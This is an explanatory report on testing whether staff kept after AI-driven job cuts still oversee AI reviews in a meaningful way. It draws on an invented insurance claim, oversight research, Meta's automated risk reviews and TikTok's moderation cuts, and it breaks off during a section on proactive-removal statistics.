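# When staff are cut because AI now does the reviewing: how to tell whether the remaining reviewers exercise real oversight

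## What it means for people to oversee an AI's reviews

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Organisations increasingly use AI for the initial check of claims, posts, products or documents, cut the specialists who used to do it, and say that the remaining staff oversee the result. Sometimes those staff do oversee it, but they might not.

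In an invented example, a customer whose insurance cover began on 1 March claims for a kitchen ceiling that a burst pipe ruined on 14 March. The file holds photographs, a repair estimate and two plumber's invoices, one of them from February. Before the staff cut, the claim goes to one of twelve specialists, who together handle 240 claims in an eight-hour day, so each claim gets 24 minutes on average. The specialist opens the February invoice, sees that it is for servicing a boiler, asks a colleague about the price of the plaster and pays the claim.

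After the cut, an AI system does the "first-pass review", meaning that it handles the file before any person sees it. The system wrongly links the February invoice to the leak and recommends refusing the claim, explaining in a fluent paragraph that the damage predates the policy. The insurer has cut nine of its twelve specialists and kept the other three, the "retained reviewers", to check or supervise the AI. Whether the customer gets her money now depends on how the insurer has organized the reviewers' work.

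### Three arrangements

A person can sign off every AI output before it takes effect. Organisations can also use routing, a rule that decides which cases go to a person and which the AI settles alone. Or the AI can settle every case, and people can then run a sampling audit, which is a full check of a random sample of the cases the AI settled alone. Organisations mix these methods.

The table shows how each arrangement affects three people facing 240 claims a day, assuming that routing sends them 15 per cent of claims and an audit covers 10 per cent. The audit rate is the example given in the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions.

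| Arrangement | Claims per reviewer per day | Minutes per claim | Claims no person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve specialists, before the cut | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| Sign-off on every output | 80 | 6 | 0 |
| Routed cases only | 12 | 40 | 204 |
| Sampling audit afterwards | 8 | 60 | 216 |

Having reviewers sign off every claim means that a person sees each one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. The limit is review capacity, the number of cases the remaining reviewers can examine properly in a given period. If a claim still needs the 24 minutes it got before the cuts, three people can examine 60 a day, but this arrangement gives them 240, which would take all twelve of the original reviewers. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122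 studies on accountability for language models, counts this among the field's unresolved tensions, since proper review reduces the efficiency that justified the system.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had twenty minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about fifteen seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were a few small design workshops, so they are better evidence of how checking feels under time pressure than of how many mistakes people miss.

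Routing saves reviewers time, but their oversight then depends on the rule that selects which claims they see. If the insurer routes only claims on which the AI reports low confidence, and the AI reports high confidence about the February invoice, no one will open it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists reliance on such handovers among common flawed assumptions. A system can register high uncertainty and still keep the case because nobody built a mechanism for passing it on.

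A sampling audit finds the mistake, if at all, after the refusal letter has gone out. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5 per cent of claims, or twelve a day. A 10 per cent sample will contain about one of the twelve, and the other eleven will go uncorrected. Over twenty working days, though, the auditors will have seen about 24 wrong outcomes among 480 claims, which is enough to estimate the error rate and perhaps to notice a recurring fault, such as misread invoices. The audit is therefore more useful for finding faults in the system than for helping a particular customer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which retrains or redesigns the system based on many cases. The paper argues that organisations often need both. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the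 most consequential, which seems right wherever the harm is hard to undo. That seems to apply less to a claim for a damaged ceiling, which the insurer can reopen.

### Meaningful and nominal oversight

Oversight can be meaningful or nominal under any of the three arrangements. Meaningful oversight is review by people who can detect the AI's errors and change the outcome, and who do so in practice. Nominal oversight exists on paper but has little or no chance of changing a wrong outcome. The EDPS makes nearly the same distinction, between involvement that improves the decisions and involvement that is only a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

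Chaturvedi and colleagues call the review of a single case ceremonial when it amounts to formal sign-off, and substantive when the reviewer actively questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. They report repeated warnings in the literature that sign-off turns ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or when the AI's output is fluent enough. A signature on every file is therefore weak evidence of substantive review. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) goes further and holds that oversight depends on being prepared and in a position to intervene, not on taking part in every decision. On that view, three auditors who reopen wrong refusals and get the invoice problem fixed are overseers, while three people who click "approve" 80 times a day may not be.

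Review can be meaningful only if the reviewer has competence, time, access to the evidence, authority to change the outcome, and protection from penalty for changing it. The refused ceiling claim, now with one of the remaining reviewers, shows why all five are necessary.

The reviewer can save the claim only if she knows what a boiler-service invoice looks like. If she has never handled claims herself, the paragraph about earlier damage will seem right to her. If she has the knowledge but only forty seconds, she will read the paragraph and skip the attachments. If she has enough time but her screen shows only the AI's summary, she can't find the invoice. If she finds it but can only type a comment, nobody will read the comment before the letter goes out. And if she has every power she needs but her bonus shrinks with each reversal, she will learn to reverse very little. In each case the customer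 gets the same refusal, and the log records that a human reviewed the claim. More of one condition does not make up for the lack of another, so an expert with an hour to review the claim still can't change the outcome if she has no authority.

When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence, and sometimes followed its output uncritically.

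Poland's job centres failed several conditions for real oversight at once. Between 2014 and 2019 they used a profiling algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Clerks formally had the final say. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they accepted the algorithm's choice in just over 99 cases in 100, mostly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

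Sterz and colleagues, as summarised by Faas and colleagues, give a largely overlapping list of conditions: an overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which a tired person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. The main difference is motivation, which an outsider can hardly inspect. Protection from penalty is easier to check, and fear of penalty is one cause of poor motivation. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, the EDPS reports that many employees processed notices without proper review under targets that rewarded volume. They had the power and the understanding to review the notices properly. The EDPS checklist accordingly includes whether operators can halt a whole system "without risk of reprisal".

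### Bainbridge's ironies

Competence is the only one of the five conditions that the staff cut itself can destroy. The classic account of how this happens is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers industrial process control and flight decks. Designers in both settings automated normal operation and left a human operator to monitor the system and take over when something went wrong.

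Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the difficult part. Taking over is then harder than the old job was, because the operator steps in when something unusual has happened. Yet operators gained their skill by doing the old job. Physical skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback, and people recall it less efficiently the less often they need it. Classroom instruction does not replace this practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first generation of monitors, who had once run the plants by hand, were relying on skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

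Monitoring a computer is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The assignment is also odd, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task", because the organisation installed the computer for doing the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it does the job well.

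Much of this applies to the insurer. The specialist could recognise a boiler invoice on sight because she had handled thousands of routine claims. Routing now takes those claims away from the retained reviewers and sends them the difficult ones. Their successors will handle difficult claims without ever having practised on routine ones. The resulting loss of ability to do a task unaided, in one person or a whole organisation, is called deskilling.

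The "impossible task" applies less well to reviewing AI recommendations. Bainbridge was writing about processes that can run out of control in minutes or seconds, and she concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A claims reviewer with forty minutes can set the AI's recommendation aside and work the file from the beginning, but with six minutes she is much closer to the plant operator's position. Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. It does give an assessor good reason to test reviewers' skill. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training those people.

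### What a high approval rate can mean

Suppose the insurer reports that its reviewers approve 99 per cent of the AI's recommendations. Is that good news?

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "fictional human oversight" to describe an arrangement that people ostensibly supervise but in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgement. They want organisations to test explicitly whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to review, instead of just claiming that a human is in the loop. These match the five conditions above. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common fictional oversight is. Its most useful point for an assessor is that reviewers may approve most outputs unchanged because the model is strong or because the review is ceremonial,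 and an assessor should not confuse the two.

A little arithmetic shows why the figure alone cannot settle it. The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that reviewers detect. If reviewers act on every error they detect and never overturn a correct output, then

override rate = AI error rate × catch rate.

Reviewers at two firms might each override 1 per cent of their AI's decisions. At the first firm, the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the reviewers catch every error. At the second, the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the reviewers catch one error in ten, so 9 per cent of all decisions are wrong and bear a human signature. The second firm's reviewers may still be diligent and knowledgeable, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence shows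 it is wrong, affects competent people too.

The solution is to measure one of the two hidden quantities separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes the rule that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, regardless of how the process document describes the job. The rule works only with enough cases. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a reviewer who sees 20 cases has an 82 per cent chance of meeting no error at all, so a record of no overrides doesn't show a failure to review. Over 500 cases that chance falls below 1 per cent. The Polish figure is open to the same doubt, since clerks would also rarely override a very accurate algorithm, but their reported reasons for not overriding make it damning.

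### Reasons to keep reviewers other than accuracy

Some organisations keep reviewers who do little to improve accuracy, and they may have decent reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to play in an automated decision. The most obvious is correcting errors, which can matter a great deal. An audit of Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud found that 93 per cent of its findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer took part. The two sets of cases may have differed, and 44 per cent is still a very high error rate. Other roles have nothing to do with accuracy, such as giving reasons, showing respect to the person affected, slowing things down, or preserving someone's job.

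For an employer that has just cut its specialists, one reason to keep a person overseeing the AI's reviews is that the law may require it. The EU's AI Act requires that a human be able to override high-risk systems, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that organisations using these systems must also assign competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. For stand-alone high-risk systems, these duties will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does.

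Customers may also trust a decision more when a person takes responsibility for it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. They note that a human could make a decision look more legitimate even if the human's explanation of it is inaccurate, which is a reason for some suspicion.

The third motive is liability, since a named reviewer can be blamed. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, although a confusing steering interface had contributed to the crash. Gaube and colleagues call the general pattern an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

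None of these motives is disreputable in itself, and a firm can have several of them while also wanting to catch errors. But a reviewer whose job is to reassure customers needs different things from one whose job is to find the February invoice. An assessor should ask early on what the organisation wants its reviewers to do. If it wants them to catch the AI's mistakes, the assessor can test whether they do.

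### The order of an assessment

It makes sense to start by establishing who reviewed what before the cut, which of the three arrangements replaced them, and how many cases now reach a person, so that later figures can be compared with a baseline. The next step is to look at the organisation's own evidence that quality has held, since the organisation may already have run the audit that would answer the question.

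The assessor next checks whether reviewers have enough time and authority, because both are easy to check and either can end the inquiry. An elaborate test of judgement has little point if reviewers have forty seconds a file or cannot change an outcome. If both look adequate, the assessor measures the catch rate, for instance by placing known errors among real cases ("seeded errors"). The assessor then tests how well reviewers work without the AI, since a good catch rate today may depend on experience that nobody is replacing. The legal tests come later because they depend largely on facts that the earlier steps establish. The last step is to decide how many reviewers the work needs, which may be more or fewer than three.

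## Establishing what was cut and what the remaining staff now do

An assessor first needs to record, for the periods before and after the cuts, how many people reviewed cases, how many cases came in, who saw a case by default, who could ask for a human review, and what the organisation audited. A manager at the organisation could probably complete this record in a day, but an outsider has to piece it together from documents written for other purposes, and some entries will stay blank.

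Headcount means little without the number of cases. If the insurer with the burst-pipe claim had also lost three quarters of its customers, its three retained reviewers would have as much time for each claim as the twelve specialists had.

The default matters because most cases follow it. A company can truthfully say that human review is still available even when almost nobody requests it. It also matters who can request it, because the customer with the ruined ceiling has every reason to want a person to open her file, while a manager with a backlog may prefer that nobody does. The audit entry covers the cases that no person saw at the time.

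Each entry also needs a date, because an AI system that went live six months after the staff left could not have taken over their work.

### Where outsiders can find the record

In the United States, the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require employers to file notices of large layoffs. Blake (2026) used these notices to report, in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, that Comcast planned to lay off 634 people in Philadelphia, 159 in Washington state and 82 in Livermore, California. The notices give the number, place and month of the layoffs, but they don't show who will do the work now or, unless the employer also lists job titles, what work those people did.

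Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers that file a federal layoff notice with its Labor Department to disclose whether the layoffs relate to AI or another technological change, according to *Beware the AI Job-Cutting Trap* (Carsen, 2026). A New York bill, still pending when Carsen wrote, would require annual reports on how many workers a business's use of AI had displaced, how many had lost hours and how many posts would stay empty.

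In Britain and the EU, an employer planning large redundancies must consult staff representatives and give them its reasons, the numbers and the categories of worker in writing. These papers may be the best single source because they describe jobs, but outsiders see them only if somebody publishes them. Internal memos reach the public through leaks, usually as the few sentences a reporter chose to quote. Listed companies tend to write regulatory filings carefully and vaguely because they risk penalties for misleading investors. Letters to legislators are useful because the legislators choose the questions and anyone can see which ones the company avoided.

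### Meta's reviews before 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a good case to practise on. Journalists obtained internal documents about its new review process and the job cuts that followed, and Meta has responded publicly.

Before Meta launched a feature, teams of reviewers checked whether it could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, NPR, 2025) reports that people did this work almost entirely by hand, and that no update could go out to users until the risk assessors had approved it. Current and former employees told NPR that an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, had made privacy reviews compulsory. After Meta violated that 2012 agreement, a 2019 settlement cost the company $5 billion and required independent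 audits every other year until 2039, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports an average case volume of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, or about 21,600 a year. The page dates from after the change, so the earlier volume is unknown.

### The process that Meta introduced in 2025

The documents that Allyn and Bond obtained described a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of all risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team has to meet. The team itself verifies that it has met them before it launches. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams", and one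 employee told NPR that the roll-out had sped up through April and May.

If the 90 per cent applies to the 1,800 monthly reviews, the AI system settles about 1,620 of them and people see about 180.

The change in who can ask for a human review may matter more than that percentage, which got most of the attention. People still review some projects, such as those involving new risks, but no longer by default. The product team decides whether a project gets a human review. The same team also answers the questionnaire the AI system relies on, and confirms at the end that it has done what the system required.

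Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that product managers and engineers are mostly not privacy experts and that Meta judges them on other things, including how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks", though he accepted that Meta could usefully automate part of the process. Krieger had left three years earlier and could not have seen the new system at work, but his complaint is about incentives, which an outsider can check. Meta's own page now describes privacy as "a core component of performance evaluation" for its engineering teams. If so, the incentive to put speed ahead of privacy is weaker than Krieger feared, though Meta does not publish how it weighs the two.

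Other insiders were harsher, including a former executive who told NPR that launching more things faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, creates higher risks. An employee close to the reviews called the plan "fairly irresponsible". Both spoke anonymously, and people whose own work is at stake have an interest in presenting it as important, but they also know best what reviewers used to catch. By contrast, Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, argued that a company wanting both speed and quality needs more AI because "humans can only do so much", but that people need to check the systems.

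### Meta's replies

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said that it audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed.

The first reply is hard to evaluate because Meta has not published a definition of low risk. NPR's documents showed Meta considering automation in AI safety, youth risk and "integrity", which covers violent content and falsehoods. This doesn't directly contradict Meta, because a decision in a high-risk area can still be low-risk, such as changing the colour of a button in a teenager's account. To judge where Meta draws the line, an assessor should ask for the written rule and a sample of the cases that only just qualified as low risk.

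Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to NPR's account. In a public conversation hosted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He nevertheless confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said the process would first apply to privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. He disputed NPR's account of who decides. In his description, people write down in advance the decisions they would have made anyway, and a system applies them so that nobody has to remember to. He said that anything the system flags, including matters the rules do not cover, goes to a person. In a LinkedIn post that June, which CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* summarises, Sherman likewise described a tool that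 flags legal and policy requirements and saves experts time.

This disagreement is partly about words. If a person writes a rule and software applies it to 1,620 projects, a person has made the rule, but it matters more for oversight that nobody has looked at the projects. Still, Sherman's point has some merit, because an auditor can test a fixed rule about deleting data far more easily than a language model's judgement of whether a feature is safe for children. The weakness of such a system is that it relies on teams' answers to a questionnaire. If a team misunderstands its own project or describes it too favourably, the software will apply the rules correctly to wrong information and won't flag the error.

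The reporting leaves it unclear whether people still review every product. Sherman's example, as IAPP reported it, was a product that passes through automated deletion rules "before reaching a final human review", but in the documents NPR saw, most products reach no such review. If Sherman was describing an exception rather than the normal path, people see perhaps one project in ten instead of signing off on all of them. An assessor could quickly settle this with one month's log.

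Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, reject AI risk assessment altogether. Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, they argue that a reviewer has to understand who will use a product and how it might go wrong in unexpected ways, while AI only replicates patterns from its training. In their view, a model trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve the same kinds of harmful product again. The claim that AI cannot identify a new risk was doubtful in 2025 and is more doubtful now. The worry about past approvals is stronger, but it applies to a system trained on those approvals, and Sherman described one that follows rules people wrote.

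Their strongest point is that replacing reviewers conveniently removes employees who might push back or become whistleblowers. Even a perfectly accurate AI system would not make up for that loss, and no audit of its accuracy would reveal it. EPIC wants regulators to require risk assessments and companies to publish them, which would also provide much of the before-and-after record.

### The cuts of October 2025

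In October 2025 Protti told Meta's risk organisation that it would lose jobs. In a memo quoted in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025), he wrote that Meta had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process, and that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". He listed the affected groups as Product Risk Program Manager, Shared Services, and Global Security & Privacy. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the cuts. According to Srivastava's *Meta to replace manual reviews with automation in new restructuring move*, Meta also merged Global Security & Privacy with two other teams, including the data protection officer's, and moved some functions to London.

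Protti gave no number. The Week's *Meta layoffs*, citing the New York Times, puts the number at more than 100 people, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. CPO Magazine, citing the same newspaper, reports that at least 100 people were either leaving or moving to other jobs. The difference matters because a reviewer who moves to another team takes her knowledge with her but can still answer a colleague's question.

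The larger gap is the number of reviewers Meta had before the cuts. Losing 100 out of 150 would be different from losing 100 out of 1,500, and Radical Compliance, which follows the compliance profession closely, did not know how many compliance staff Meta had. Company-wide figures don't help, because Meta's total workforce grew over a period in which it cut its risk reviewers. It employed 75,945 people in June 2025, by Shibu's account, and about 78,000 in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta then laid off about a tenth of its workforce, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the remaining reviewers lost their jobs.

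### Meta's account in March 2026

Five months after the cuts, Protti publicly described the arrangement in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. In most cases, he wrote, "AI is doing a first pass" while experts are "double checking for accuracy", supervising the system and concentrating on the most novel and important cases. The AI system also fills in documents in advance, scans proposals and code for problems during development, and suggests solutions. Protti's stated aim was a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback".

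Experts who are "double checking" might look at all 1,800 projects a month or only 18 of them, though a reader could easily assume that they sign off every decision. Protti wants manual work to be the fallback, which suggests the number is much closer to 18. The Week describes AI reviewing low-risk updates and people auditing them later, which also suggests a small share. If so, Meta's arrangement mixes routing with sampling audits.

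The table sets out the record as far as public sources allow.

| Entry | Before 2025 | By March 2026 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Not published | About 100 fewer reviewers after October 2025 | How many reviewers Meta had, and how many remain |
| Case volume | Not published | About 1,800 a month | How many reach a person |
| Who sees a case by default | A human risk assessor | An AI system, under a plan covering up to 90 per cent of cases | The share Meta has actually automated |
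| Who may ask for human review | Nobody had to ask | The product team; the system also passes on what it flags | How often teams ask, and how often the system flags |
| What Meta audits | Not published | Automated decisions that no person assessed | Sample size, selection, error rate and what happens after an error |

The record may also differ by region. According to an internal announcement that NPR saw, decisions about products and data in the European Union would remain with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

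The missing audit figures are the most serious gap, because Meta relies on the audit to answer its critics. If the AI system gets 5 per cent of its 1,620 monthly decisions wrong, it makes 81 errors a month. An audit of 1 per cent of the decisions would cover 16 of them, with a 44 per cent chance that none is wrong. An audit of 10 per cent would cover 162 and should find about eight errors. Meta could truthfully say in either case that it audits automated decisions, but it would learn little from a month of auditing at the lower rate.

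Meta lists three checks on the programme from outside the product teams: an internal audit function, a board committee of independent directors that meets at least quarterly, and an independent third-party assessment. The answers may well exist, but Meta has not made public whether any of these checks includes a fresh review of individual decisions. An auditor can confirm that every questionnaire is complete and every requirement is ticked, and still miss that the AI system overlooked the main risk.

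Despite these gaps, the record supports fairly firm conclusions on two entries. Meta moved the default from a person to an AI system, and it gave product teams much of the power to bring a person back in. The quality of the remaining reviewers' oversight therefore depends heavily on decisions by people who are not risk reviewers. This doesn't show that the oversight is nominal. A hundred experts with 180 difficult projects a month could do excellent work, and they might do better than when they spent their days on routine forms.

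### Whether AI caused the cut

Automation may not have taken over the reviewers' work, because employers sometimes blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice critics call "AI washing". Umar Ruhi, who researches digital transformation at the University of Ottawa, uses the term for cuts that have more to do with changing strategy and rebalancing costs than with AI. He sees Meta's 2026 layoffs as partly AI washing and partly genuine restructuring around AI.

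The best-known count of AI-attributed job cuts in the United States comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Employers cited AI for 142,393 announced cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Nobody has verified the reasons employers gave.

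The monthly figures are a reason for caution. CME Group (2026) reports that employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The jump from October to November is too large to reflect a change in what AI can do, but a few big employers announcing long-term plans could produce it. The yearly figures are ambiguous too. Employers announced 41 per cent fewer cuts overall than in 2025, and cuts not attributed to AI roughly halved, from about 1.1 million to 550,000. AI may be causing a growing share of layoffs, but some employers who would once have cited restructuring may also now be citing AI.

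Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Allstate named AI as a factor in its cuts. The counts do not show how many of these jobs involved reviewing claims.

Labour statistics give little support to the idea of mass replacement. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". AI could still be replacing people in a small occupation such as product risk review, because national figures would hardly show it. The article's test is more useful for a single employer. If the employer cannot say which work its plan redesigns, the plan looks a lot like plain cost cutting.

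Companies do not always exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. When the software company Monday.com announced more than 600 job cuts, a fifth of its workforce, it cited an "AI-driven growth strategy", but its co-chief executive wrote in a memo that the aim was not to "replace people with AI". McEachran (2026), in *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making*, reports both statements and cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99 per cent of 825 senior executives expected to reduce headcount within two years. With pressure to cut so widespread, some managers will cut staff before the AI system is ready.

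Job cuts attributed to AI are worse for oversight if the AI can't do the work. If the system can handle 90 per cent of Meta's reviews, people have about 180 a month to examine. If it can properly handle only half, 900 need a person, which is five times the number Meta staffed for. The extra 720 will probably go through on the AI system's decision, since that is the default. Meta would then have lost reviewers without replacing the work they did, while its description of the process stayed the same.

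The quickest way to check for AI washing is to compare dates. Meta's new process was spreading by April 2025 and the cuts came in October, so the system was in use for about half a year before the reviewers left. Protti's memo also names the work that changed, which many announcements don't do. Both facts are evidence against pure AI washing.

Other evidence suggests the cuts had additional causes. Radical Compliance points out that the quoted parts of the memo mention automation but never AI, and calls it plausible that a company that had hired too fast was simply tidying up its processes. That might be good for oversight, since a fixed rule that deletes data on schedule may be more dependable than a language model. The Week cites reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing down products. If so, the company might have cut reviewers whether or not the system was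 ready.

The assessor should also find out where the old work went, because some of it may have gone to neither AI nor the retained reviewers. At Meta, product teams now verify for themselves that they have met the requirements. Elsewhere the work may go to contractors, or come back later under a new job title. Carsen cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar functions by 2027, though Gartner was writing about customer service.

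Using a system for six months does not prove that it works. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta cancelled a second wave of layoffs in 2026, under a separate plan called Project OT, when its AI agents underdelivered. To judge whether the risk-review system was ready in October 2025, an assessor would need to know how often it was wrong between April and September, and whether Meta had checked this before deciding whom to let go.

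## Checking the claim that quality has held: content moderation at TikTok and Meta

Content moderation means checking what people post against a platform's rules and taking down what breaks them. TikTok and Meta have both cut moderation staff while giving more of the work to AI, and both say moderation has improved as a result.

A moderator can leave up a post that breaks the rules (a missed violation) or take down one that doesn't (a wrongful removal). A system that deleted every post would have no missed violations but many wrongful removals, so evidence that quality has held must count both. It must also compare similar posts from before and after the staff cut. The figure TikTok cites most often doesn't measure either kind of mistake.

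### TikTok's case for cutting its London staff

In February 2025, six months before TikTok announced the cuts, its public policy director, Ali Law, told MPs how the company divided moderation between AI and people. He said an AI system screens every video on upload and is good at spotting things like pornography and blood (transcript, House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, 2025). For hateful behaviour and misinformation, he said, the system may refer videos to human moderators, "who have to use their nuance, skills and training". When an MP asked whether AI could yet identify AI-generated material without a human, Law said he was not a technical person and could not give a definitive answer.

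TikTok then put more than 400 London trust-and-safety jobs at risk. The best available baseline is the Communication Workers Union's estimate, during an earlier round of cuts, that the UK division had about 500 people, reported in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). If that estimate was roughly right and TikTok hired few people in between, the new plan would remove most of the division.

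The TUC (2025), Britain's federation of trade unions, wrote to MPs that the plan would effectively end content moderation in London. Academics and online-safety campaigners also signed the letter. The signatories objected that "unproven" AI and badly paid workers in places like Kenya or the Philippines would take over the work. They also accused TikTok of union-busting, because it had announced the cuts eight days before staff were due to vote on union recognition, despite 40 per cent growth in its UK and European revenue.

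TikTok rejected the accusation. The timing is suspicious, but even if the company did cut staff to avoid a union, its AI system could still be excellent. The union vote matters more for its effect on what outsiders can learn. According to the TUC, the workers wanted a union partly to protect whistleblowers, and without whistleblowers the public depends more on TikTok's own figures.

The Independent reported that Law told the committee on 20 October that the changes were "solely designed to improve the speed and efficacy" of moderation and that most of the people affected were "not in front line moderation roles". About a third worked in a team responsible for services like data labelling, according to the technology news site DIGIT. This weakens the unions' claim that 400 frontline moderators were lost. But back-office staff can matter just as much for quality, because those who label videos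 supply the answers that an AI system learns from and is often checked against.

The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote back to ask how many roles would go and whether TikTok had assessed the risks. She said that TikTok's reasoning "appears to contradict" its earlier evidence, according to MLex's *TikTok defends plans to reduce content moderation staff in the UK* (2025). The contradiction is weaker than it sounds, because Law had said in February that people handle the subtle cases, and that could remain true with people elsewhere. Sky News, in a report carried by the Jersey radio station Channel 103, understood that agency workers abroad would replace some of the London moderators. If so, a test of the AI alone could not show whether quality had held, because TikTok was changing the people as well as the software.

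In its next letter, dated 7 November, TikTok claimed that "the evidence suggests" moderation would become faster and more effective, and that its analysis pointed to a "positive impact on user safety". The committee complained that TikTok had shared neither the data nor the risk assessment behind these claims. Onwurah said the company had "come up empty", as Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reported.

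In another letter to the committee, Law gave two reasons for keeping some information back: commercial confidentiality, and the danger that malicious actors would use it to get past TikTok's defences. The second reason has some merit, because people could use a list of the signals that trigger a removal to avoid them, and a propagandist could use even the error rate for each language to choose which language to post in. But select committees can take evidence in confidence, so this is a poor reason for showing MPs nothing.

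### What "over 99 per cent" measures

TikTok's spokesperson responded to the committee's complaint with the company's quarterly statistics. TikTok had taken down "over 99% of violative content we removed" before anyone reported it, and more than 90 per cent before it got any views.

The important words are "we removed". The figure is

proactive share = videos removed before any user reported them ÷ all videos removed.

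The proactive removal rate doesn't count harmful videos that stay up. Suppose users upload 1,000 videos that break the rules. On one platform, the AI removes 990 and moderators remove the other ten after users report them. On a second platform, the AI removes 495, moderators remove five after reports, and 500 stay up. Both platforms can report that 99 per cent of their removals were proactive.

The proactive share can rise because moderation got worse. Suppose the AI removes 950 of the 1,000 videos and staff who deal with user reports remove the other 50, which makes the proactive share 95 per cent. The company then cuts most of those staff, and the rest have time to remove only ten. The AI still removes 950 videos, 40 more harmful videos stay up, and the proactive share rises to 99 per cent (950 out of 960). Wrongful removals by the AI also raise the share, because a harmless video deleted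 on upload counts as a proactive removal unless somebody appeals and the company corrects the count.

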